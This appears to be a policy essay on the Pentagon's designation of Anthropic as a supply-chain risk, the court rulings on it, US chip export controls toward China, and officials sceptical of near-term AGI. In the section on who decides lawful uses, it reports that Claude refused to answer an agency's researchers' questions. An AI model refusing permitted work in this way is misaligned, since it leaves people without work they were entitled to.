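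Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits.

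Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Washington normally reserves the designation for adversaries such as China, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*, but Hegseth applied it to one of the companies most insistent that America must beat China.

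### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war.

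| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
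| Failure to give the required notice | Unlawful | Harmless |

The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court distinguished the California decision without rejecting it, because the 2018 act defines a supply chain risk more broadly. The majority held that the act did not require the government to show that Anthropic meant any harm. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the act did require this, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

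The disagreement is about motive, and both courts had evidence. Hegseth's ultimatum concerned only the contract term, and the Washington judges had already written in April that Anthropic's refusal prompted the designation, in an order reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). However, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo written after two of the three measures she was reviewing. The government had since abandoned the memo's main claim, that Anthropic had a back door into Claude after delivery, and was left arguing that it could not trust the company, partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth also banned contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, which looks much more like punishment.

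Lin also thought it contradictory to call a company essential to national security and then, within a few days, a danger to it. Both threats could have come from the same fear, though, since an army has most reason to worry about an unreliable supplier when it depends on that supplier. But that fear would have justified finding a replacement, whereas after the designation the Pentagon told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

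In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's injunction blocks the broader designation, but the Pentagon can still remove Claude from its own systems and order its contractors to stop using it in defence work. Civilian agencies can buy Claude. The General Services Administration agreed in August 2025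 to make it available to all three branches of government, and signed the discount contract with Anthropic in October 2026.

### Who decides what is lawful

The government's best argument is that a supplier that forbids a lawful use replaces a democratic government's decision with its own. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws and courts interpret them, but nobody elected Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on.

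There is a precedent for this fear that a company could limit what an army does in war. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to the coast of Russian-occupied Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack Russian ships. Anthropic, by contrast, cannot reach the Pentagon's copy of Claude to switch it off. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court found it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory send updates. A model can also refuse tasks because of its training, without anyone intervening. The court cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions. This was probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff were using the ordinary commercial version until Anthropic resolved the problem.

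Anthropic replied that it was not trying to run the military. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. The parties dispute that last point, and the appeals court relied on evidence that Anthropic had said one potential operation would break its terms. Amodei also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. A company is well placed to warn about the reliability of its own product, but whether surveillance law is adequate is a political judgement, on which Amodei has no more authority than any other citizen.

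But a company does not need political authority to refuse a sale. In 2016 Pfizer stopped distributors from supplying its drugs for executions, which are lawful in many American states, and those states had to find other drugs or methods. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At the appeal hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said that a government that did not trust the model could simply stop buying it. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, answered that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" and that the Pentagon had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The need to act quickly could justify removing Claude from military systems at once, but a contractor that used it to write advertisements posed no urgent danger.

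The Pentagon also said that Anthropic's limits were unnecessary because law and military policy already covered them. If so, it would have conceded little beyond the principle by accepting them. But existing law and policy offer less protection than this suggests. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force without banning such weapons, and a defence secretary can rewrite it. "All lawful uses" therefore also covers uses that become lawful after the company signs. Amodei thinks one of his examples, recording public conversations, may already be lawful.

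The case for a democratic lead in AI also became an argument against the administration. In October, 17 former national security officials, including Jake Sullivan, told the appeals court that excluding Anthropic could leave the government without access to advanced AI while it competes with China. They pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Anthropic published *2028*, its request for policies to lengthen the American lead, ten weeks after Hegseth signed the designation. It was asking for a longer lead for a government it accused in court of unlawful retaliation. This makes sense if Amodei expects courts and elections to correct an American government but not a Chinese one. Lin's ruling supports that expectation, although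 it came six months after Trump's order and left the Pentagon's other designation in place.

### The other suppliers

By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). A company can keep its model out of a surveillance programme, but its refusal may do little to stop the programme if three competitors are available.

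It is less clear what the competitors agreed to. Canadian Lawyer, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's demands. Yet Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI published three limits on its defence work. Its contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, or high-stakes automated decisions. Anthropic lost its contracts because it defended limits close to the first two.

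Both reports could be true if OpenAI's limits only restate what law and policy already require, because the Pentagon could then accept them and still use the company's AI for any lawful purpose. If the limits go further, the Pentagon gave OpenAI roughly what it had refused Anthropic, which would make Lin's finding of retaliation more convincing. The contract's wording would show which is the case. OpenAI says that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", and that it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI. In November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking which uses OpenAI meant.

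Google has grown more willing to work with the Pentagon over several years. In 2018 it decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage after thousands of employees protested. In February 2025 it dropped a public promise not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Some of its staff still disagree, and in March 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Four technology trade associations also backed Anthropic in court, as did Dean Ball, who had helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan.

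Musk has the closest relationship with the Pentagon. In September Hegseth made him a co-leader of Project Meridian, a panel that advises on future military technology. It works under Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei. Watchdog groups sued over the panel's secrecy, and in November a judge described its work as "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). In his essay, Amodei asks the public to watch the ties between AI companies and governments. A supplier that agrees with the government needs watching at least as much as one that argues with it, because agreement usually leaves no court records.

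### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The government can also control an AI company by deciding who else can use its models. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence and can be sent without first publishing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to impose export controls on AI models through such letters. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use its Fable and Mythos models, including foreigners living in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the requirement also applied to Anthropic's own non-citizen staff.

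The company switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including American customers, to make sure it complied with the order. It said the government had not given specific details of its security concern (The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026)). The department ended the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules worldwide.

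Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)). Amodei's June essay had also proposed a power to block dangerous models. The administration used a similar power without the process he wanted, a risk for anyone who asks a government for new authority.

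The most worrying part of the order for allies is that it made no distinction among foreigners, so it treated a British civil servant like a Chinese intelligence officer. If Commerce can withdraw access with a letter, no American company can promise the members of the coalition Amodei proposed that same month that they will keep it.

Washington could give coalition members firmer assurance of access to AI models. American export rules already let companies send many controlled goods to close allies without individual licences, and the Commerce Department could extend a similar exemption to AI models and commit to giving notice before withdrawing it. That would have spared allied governments an overnight loss of access in June. Protecting them from a president determined to cut them off would also require Congress to limit the department's powers.

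## Chip sales to China: advice taken and advice refused

Many of the AI companies' requests were too vague for anyone to check whether governments granted them. The requests about chip exports are easier to judge. Anthropic repeatedly and publicly asked Washington to keep particular chips out of China, Nvidia asked for permission to sell them, and the Commerce Department had to decide.

### Amodei's case and Huang's

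Amodei argues that chips are the one essential input to powerful AI that China cannot supply for itself. He thinks cheaper training methods do not remove the need for chips, because companies spend the savings on training a better model. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he added that China is several years behind in making the best chips in quantity, and that he expects powerful AI within those years. He compared selling China chips now to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing had made the casings.

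Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, argues that selling chips to China keeps its software developers on American technology. He says about half the world's AI researchers are Chinese and that they will write for whatever chips they can get. Most of them have learned to use CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving to another make of chip is expensive. If they stay, he argues, American chips remain the obvious choice everywhere and Nvidia has more money for research. If Washington cuts them off, Huawei gets a huge home market to itself and can later sell abroad. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, put it more bluntly on television in July 2025, saying he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

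Both men have money at stake. Nvidia wants the sales, while Anthropic gains from weaker Chinese competitors and from having more chips left for American buyers.

Their disagreement depends partly on whether an American chip sold in China replaces a Huawei chip or adds to China's total. It adds to the total if Huawei can already sell everything it makes. Pak (2026), in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, who said that Chinese chipmakers had not kept up with demand and that developers there still told him they preferred Nvidia. This supports Amodei's position for now. But Triolo thought supply could improve from 2027, after which American sales would be more likely to take business from Huawei, as Huang assumes. People who expect powerful AI in 2027 therefore have reason to side with Amodei,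 while those who expect it in 20 years should worry more about Huawei.

### The first controls, 2022 and 2023

No model developer had campaigned publicly for chip controls when the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced them in October 2022. The bureau's stated aim, quoted in Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), was to restrict China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications", with no mention of a race to AGI.

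Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the computing power of its best chips but exchanged data with each other more slowly, putting them just outside the limits. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap by dropping connection speed from its test. It also extended the licence requirement to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) said that China wanted AI in order to surpass the American military, and that advanced models could help it design weapons and surveillance systems. It also defended the haste of the original rule, saying a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

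The bureau had already heard Huang's main argument from a member of Congress, who passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap American companies left. The bureau replied that it shared the concern about putting American firms at a disadvantage, but it tightened the controls anyway. Amodei had asked senators that July to secure the chip supply chain, though officials hardly needed his advice to notice the H800.

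### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and another for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule's stated aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

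Nvidia called the rule misguided and wanted it scrapped. In March OpenAI asked the Trump administration to keep the rule's three tiers of countries but move many more into the top one. On 30 April Anthropic asked for a stricter version, in which countries in the middle tier could buy fewer chips without a licence, and for more money to enforce it. Anthropic also said smugglers had hidden chips in false baby bumps and among live lobsters, claims Nvidia dismissed as "tall tales".

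Two weeks later, on 13 May, Commerce announced that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two reasons: that the rule would have stifled innovation with new paperwork, and that it would have offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The same day, Commerce warned companies about letting American chips train Chinese models, so it had loosened sales to the rest of the world but kept its objections to China.

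Nvidia got what it asked for, and in practice so did OpenAI, which announced its Abu Dhabi data centre nine days later. Commerce promised a replacement rule but did not issue one for 18 months. Pillsbury reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether a press release that cancels a rule counts as a rule.

### The H20 and the H200

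Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits. It has less than a sixth of the H200's computing power, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei wrote that sales of the H20 to China were still legal and should be banned. The leaders of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked for the same thing that month. In April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China, citing the risk that buyers would put it in a supercomputer.

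This was the closest Amodei came to getting what he had asked for, and it lasted about three months. In July, after Huang had met Trump, Nvidia said the government would let it sell the H20 again. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Huang's access to Trump presumably helped, but Lutnick said the administration had included the chips in a trade deal to get magnets made from Chinese rare earths, metals used in missiles, motors and drones.

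The dispute over the more powerful H200 brought Amodei and Huang to Washington in the same week. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, reported that Amodei met administration officials and senators from both parties on 4 December. Anthropic called the talks "productive and substantive". Huang discussed exports with Trump that week and told reporters that the restrictions had not slowed China down. On 8 December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government.

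Commerce put this into a rule on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse licences for such chips with a decision on each application. Officials said this was necessary to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI, the same goal that Amodei gives for refusing the sales. They set several conditions:

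- The seller must certify that exports will not delay any American customer's order.
- China can receive no more than half as many units of a chip as American customers have.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The first condition resembles a bill that Nvidia had just defeated. The Gain AI Act, which Anthropic supported, would have let American companies buy AI chips before Chinese ones could. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Nvidia, with the White House's support, led the lobbying that removed it from the 2025 defence bill. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it. Commerce then adopted part of the idea, but left officials to judge whether a seller had met the condition.

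Few Chinese companies, if any, received the chips. Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped selling the H200 to China. NDTV reported that Beijing had avoided the chips to develop its own industry.

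Beijing's refusal to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips hurts Huang's argument more than any American critic has. He had won permission for sales meant to keep China dependent on Nvidia, but the Chinese government did not want that dependence. Chinese companies might still buy the chips if Beijing let them, but Washington cannot make Beijing allow it.

### Rented chips, new bills and distillation

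On 15 November 2026 Commerce announced a rule against renting out restricted chips in foreign data centres, a practice Anthropic had asked the government to end. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance, Commerce's measure of computing power. That equals roughly 760 H200s, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. A data centre that already sells these companies significant computing power must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect if it wants to continue. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content. It also requires a licence for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and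 Brazil, and formally ended the Diffusion Rule.

The bureau may have trouble defending the rule in court. For years it had advised companies that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it the authority it now claims. The bureau also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that departments disagreed.

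On 8 November Huang acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that investigators suspected of smuggling chips. American officials suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset, an allegation Beijing calls unfounded. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump pressed the directors. On the day he returned, Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia. The scandal probably sped up the rule on renting but did not prompt it, since the bureau had been examining the loophole in September.

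Congress is considering three further measures as part of the annual defence bill. Banks got the first into the Senate's version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation after the H200, and restrict remote use |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment, and impose American controls on their companies if talks fail |
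| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track exported chips |

Eastland reported on 4 December that the first bill's ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues described a permanent ban. By then every congressional leader whose approval the bills needed had agreed to include them, but Congress had not yet voted. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had contributed wording on foreign data centres without endorsing the measures. Nvidia used to call chip tracking untested and perhaps infeasible. Three days before Huang testified to senators in December, the company said it would require some foreign customers to install its own tracking software.

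A former congressman argued against all three bills in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to treat commercial satellites as munitions for export purposes, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. That precedent is a fair warning, but European companies could already build good satellites, whereas China still lacks the machines to make the best chips. He reported that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. He blames the export controls for the increase, but during those months Washington was approving H200 sales and Beijing was avoiding the chips.

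Anthropic has had less success with distillation. In July, Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, said the American lead was six to nine months and could have been 12 to 18 if Chinese companies had not copied American models. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the company was closing millions of accounts involved in distillation each week. If his estimate is right, copying has cut the American lead by about half, and no rule on chips would recover the loss. He did not explain how he made the estimate, and Anthropic has an interest in blaming copying because it sells access to its models.

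American security agencies have repeated the accusation, but by September the administration had declined to sanction or blacklist the companies responsible. Some lawmakers want penalties. Amodei has meanwhile had to deny lobbying for a ban on open-weight models (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*). Beijing might help, for its own reasons. Merchants on the shopping site Taobao sell Chinese users access to Claude through foreign servers, and a Shanghai lawyer quoted by NDTV expects regulators to act because the trade leaks Chinese data.

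### Did the controls slow Chinese laboratories?

Several Chinese executives have said that limited computing power holds their companies back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He gave Chinese companies a chance of 20% or less of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower general knowledge to having less computing power for training.

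Tencent's president was more relaxed in May 2025, when he told investors that the company had enough advanced chips to train several more generations of models. Executives have reason to reassure shareholders, and to complain when doing so might loosen the controls. DeepSeek's admission in a technical paper is harder to discount, because the company gains nothing by listing its model's weaknesses.

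DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 limits. The company is the usual example of the controls failing, but its use of H800s shows a fault in the first version of the rule, which the bureau corrected in 2023. The *Financial Times* reported that when DeepSeek later tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it ran into technical failures and went back to Nvidia's.

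Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and pointed to Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, which had fallen from 95% to 50%. That figure measures the damage to Nvidia, but it is weak evidence of what Chinese laboratories can do. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that tighter rules raise costs and slow innovation at Chinese AI companies, but are "great news" for Chinese chipmakers. These effects can both be real, but the first looks larger so far, because half a year of Huawei's shipments equals about two-thirds of the American chips that Washington had approved by May.

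The export controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by months. Nobody can reliably say how many, because the gap between American and Chinese models also reflects distillation, smuggling and rented chips.

### Whose advice Washington took

| Date | Decision | Official reason | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Diffusion Rule issued | Keep advanced AI from malicious actors | Anthropic |
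| April 2025 | H20 needs a licence | Risk of use in Chinese supercomputers | Anthropic |
| May 2025 | Diffusion Rule withdrawn | Burden on companies, harm to diplomacy | Nvidia |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Trade deal; keep China on American technology | Nvidia |
| December 2025 | Congress drops Gain AI Act | None formally given | Nvidia |
| January 2026 | H200 sales allowed | American leadership in AI | Nvidia |
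| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips | Stop China using chips it cannot buy | Anthropic |

Four of these seven decisions went Nvidia's way and three went Anthropic's. Under Trump, Nvidia got four and Anthropic two. The controls of 2022 and 2023 also went against Nvidia, but the model developers had little or nothing to do with them. The developers also disagreed with each other. Altman told reporters in August 2025 that his instinct was that chip controls would not work, because China would build its own factories or find other ways round them.

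Trade with China explains some decisions better than either company's influence does. In September 2025 Commerce extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by firms already on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended that rule for a year from 10 November, after Trump and Xi agreed a truce in which Beijing guaranteed supplies of rare earths. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Washington had to "tread carefully" now that China could retaliate by withholding rare earths, and that American data centres depend on many Chinese parts. The truce did not stop Commerce from announcing the limits on renting in the same week that Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen.

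*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official said Anthropic's response to concerns about Fable 5 was to blame for the June restrictions on the company's own models, so trade does not explain them.

Neither chief executive has got the policy he wanted. Amodei wants no advanced chips sold to China. Huang wanted to sell it a version of Blackwell, but Trump refused. Trump has instead tried to allow sales of chips about a generation old in return for a share of the money. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as Eastland describes it, would write the ban on Blackwell into law and leave officials free to license the H200.

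## Officials who doubted that AGI was near or decisive

Selling China chips that are a generation old makes little sense to anyone who expects the first country with AGI to dominate the world within a few years. Such sales are easier to defend if AGI is a long way off, or if being first will matter less than Amodei and Aschenbrenner think. Several of Trump's advisers took one of these views in 2025. Officials with such doubts have made four different claims, and a person can accept one and reject the rest, though news reports tend to call all these officials sceptics.

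| Claim | Officials who have made it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is not near | Sriram Krishnan and David Sacks, 2025 | Systems that do most cognitive work as well as skilled people |
| Being first will not be decisive | Sacks, 2025; Ashwini Vaishnaw, 2026 | One company or country pulling steadily ahead |
| Companies exaggerate to get favourable rules | JD Vance and Sacks, 2025–26 | Companies asking for rules that cost them more than their competitors |
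| The race is real but the dangers are slight | Michael Kratsios, 2025; Trump, 2026 | Serious harm, or a near miss, that nobody intended |

Some officials accepted the companies' view that AI is a race but not their warnings about its dangers. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that fixating on "so-called existential risk" held back progress. A year later, Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and, in the same series of posts, called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*.

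### What officials concluded from GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people found it a smaller improvement than they had expected. Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued the point more carefully two days after the release, in a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces. He wrote that "doomers" had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind. Instead, he said, five American companies kept overtaking one another, their models scored about the same on benchmarks, and each was developing its own strengths, such as coding or mathematics. He therefore expected a balance of power between many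 AI systems and their users. He called fears of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) noted his caveat that all this could change.

Sacks also feared that a single dominant AI company might join with the state to censor and control people. Altman described two futures but left out a similar possibility, an American lead that concentrates power.

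Sacks's evidence supports less than he claimed, however. Aschenbrenner did not expect anyone to pull away until AI could do the work of an AI researcher, which he dated to about 2027, so he too would have expected the companies to be close together in 2025. Sacks's observation shows that a take-off had not happened yet, but it is weak evidence about whether one will.

Krishnan's conclusion was weaker still, because he drew it from one product. OpenAI had released two strong models, o1 and o3, in the year before GPT-5, so users had already seen much of the progress since GPT-4. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* attributed much of the debate about preparing for AGI to the releases of GPT-4, o1 and o3. Officials who judge progress by launches can underestimate it when a company gives a famous name to a modest model.

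The companies' leaders had given officials reason to doubt them. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, recalls that Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", and by the summer was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". In April, Schmidt predicted AGI within three to five years, then urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Tegmark suspected that Altman had dropped the word to avoid regulation while building the same systems. If Tegmark was right, the executives' change of tone was no better evidence than their earlier confidence, and officials were wrong to take it as a sign that the technology had changed.

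### Winning by spreading American technology

If no company is going to gain a decisive lead in AI, the contest is mostly about whose products the world uses. The Trump administration had already adopted this idea in *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, July 2025), which Sacks, Kratsios and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, signed. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", they wrote, and would gain broad economic and military benefits. An ecosystem includes chips, models and applications, and the businesses that build on them.

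The argument depends on the cost of switching, as does Huang's argument about Chinese programmers and Nvidia's chips. A foreign hospital that builds its software on American models and trains its staff to use them would have to pay to change.

To bring this about, the administration planned to offer allies "full-stack" packages of hardware, models, software and standards, according to the law firm Katten. It also promised to support American open-weight models, because businesses and universities around the world might adopt them as standards. The White House's *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes Rubio as saying the goal was that "the world continues to run on American technology". At home, the planners thought slow adoption, especially in large organisations and in fields such as healthcare, was holding America back more than any shortage of good models.

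Someone trying to reach superintelligence first would have different priorities.

| | Largest ecosystem | Superintelligence first |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as winning | Most of the world builds on American technology | An American laboratory builds it before anyone else |
| Cost of a six-month delay | Some lost customers | Possibly everything |
| Selling chips abroad | Strengthens America's position | May help rivals catch up |
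| Main task at home | Getting businesses to use AI | Automating AI research |
| When the contest ends | Never | When one side has a decisive lead |

Sacks saw the AI race mainly as a competition for the market, so he could call AGI overhyped and still worry about losing. Fortune (2026) reported that he warned in January 2026 that the US might lose the race through pessimism.

The plan does not rule out the view that AGI is near and decisive, and someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 could support most of it. Its introduction never mentions AGI or superintelligence, but the administration wanted America to have the most powerful AI systems in the world. It told intelligence agencies to monitor foreign frontier projects, and it admitted that developers often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer. The plan's comparison with the space race fits poorly with the ecosystem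 idea, because the race to the Moon had a finish line. The plan also calls for stricter enforcement of the export controls on chips and for closing loopholes in the controls on chipmaking.

Governments without a frontier company have their own reasons to prefer the ecosystem view. Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, said at Davos in January 2026 that models with 20 to 50 billion parameters could do about 95% of the work. Kimi K3, by comparison, has 2.8 trillion. If he is right, countries far from the frontier, such as India, can still get most of the benefits. India has an interest in believing this, but his estimate agrees with the American planners' view that adoption is the bottleneck. It also suggests a problem for those planners, because customers who need only a small model can easily use a free Chinese one.

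### The charge of regulatory capture

At an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. A captured regulator might, for example, write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Vance said that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the incumbent, according to Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*.

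In October 2025, after Jack Clark published an essay about his fears of AI, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Jones). The next month, he attributed much of the public's dislike of AI to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

By September 2026 the companies were asking for more, and the accusation had become more specific. Sacks wrote that they wanted to suspend antitrust law to form a cartel, and to replace product liability with government approval. If a company's model helps someone carry out a damaging cyberattack, the victims may sue, and the company would have a better defence if the government had approved the model first. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, shared Sacks's concern about liability, although he wanted more oversight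 than Sacks did. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent told the laboratories "we cannot absolve you of responsibility".

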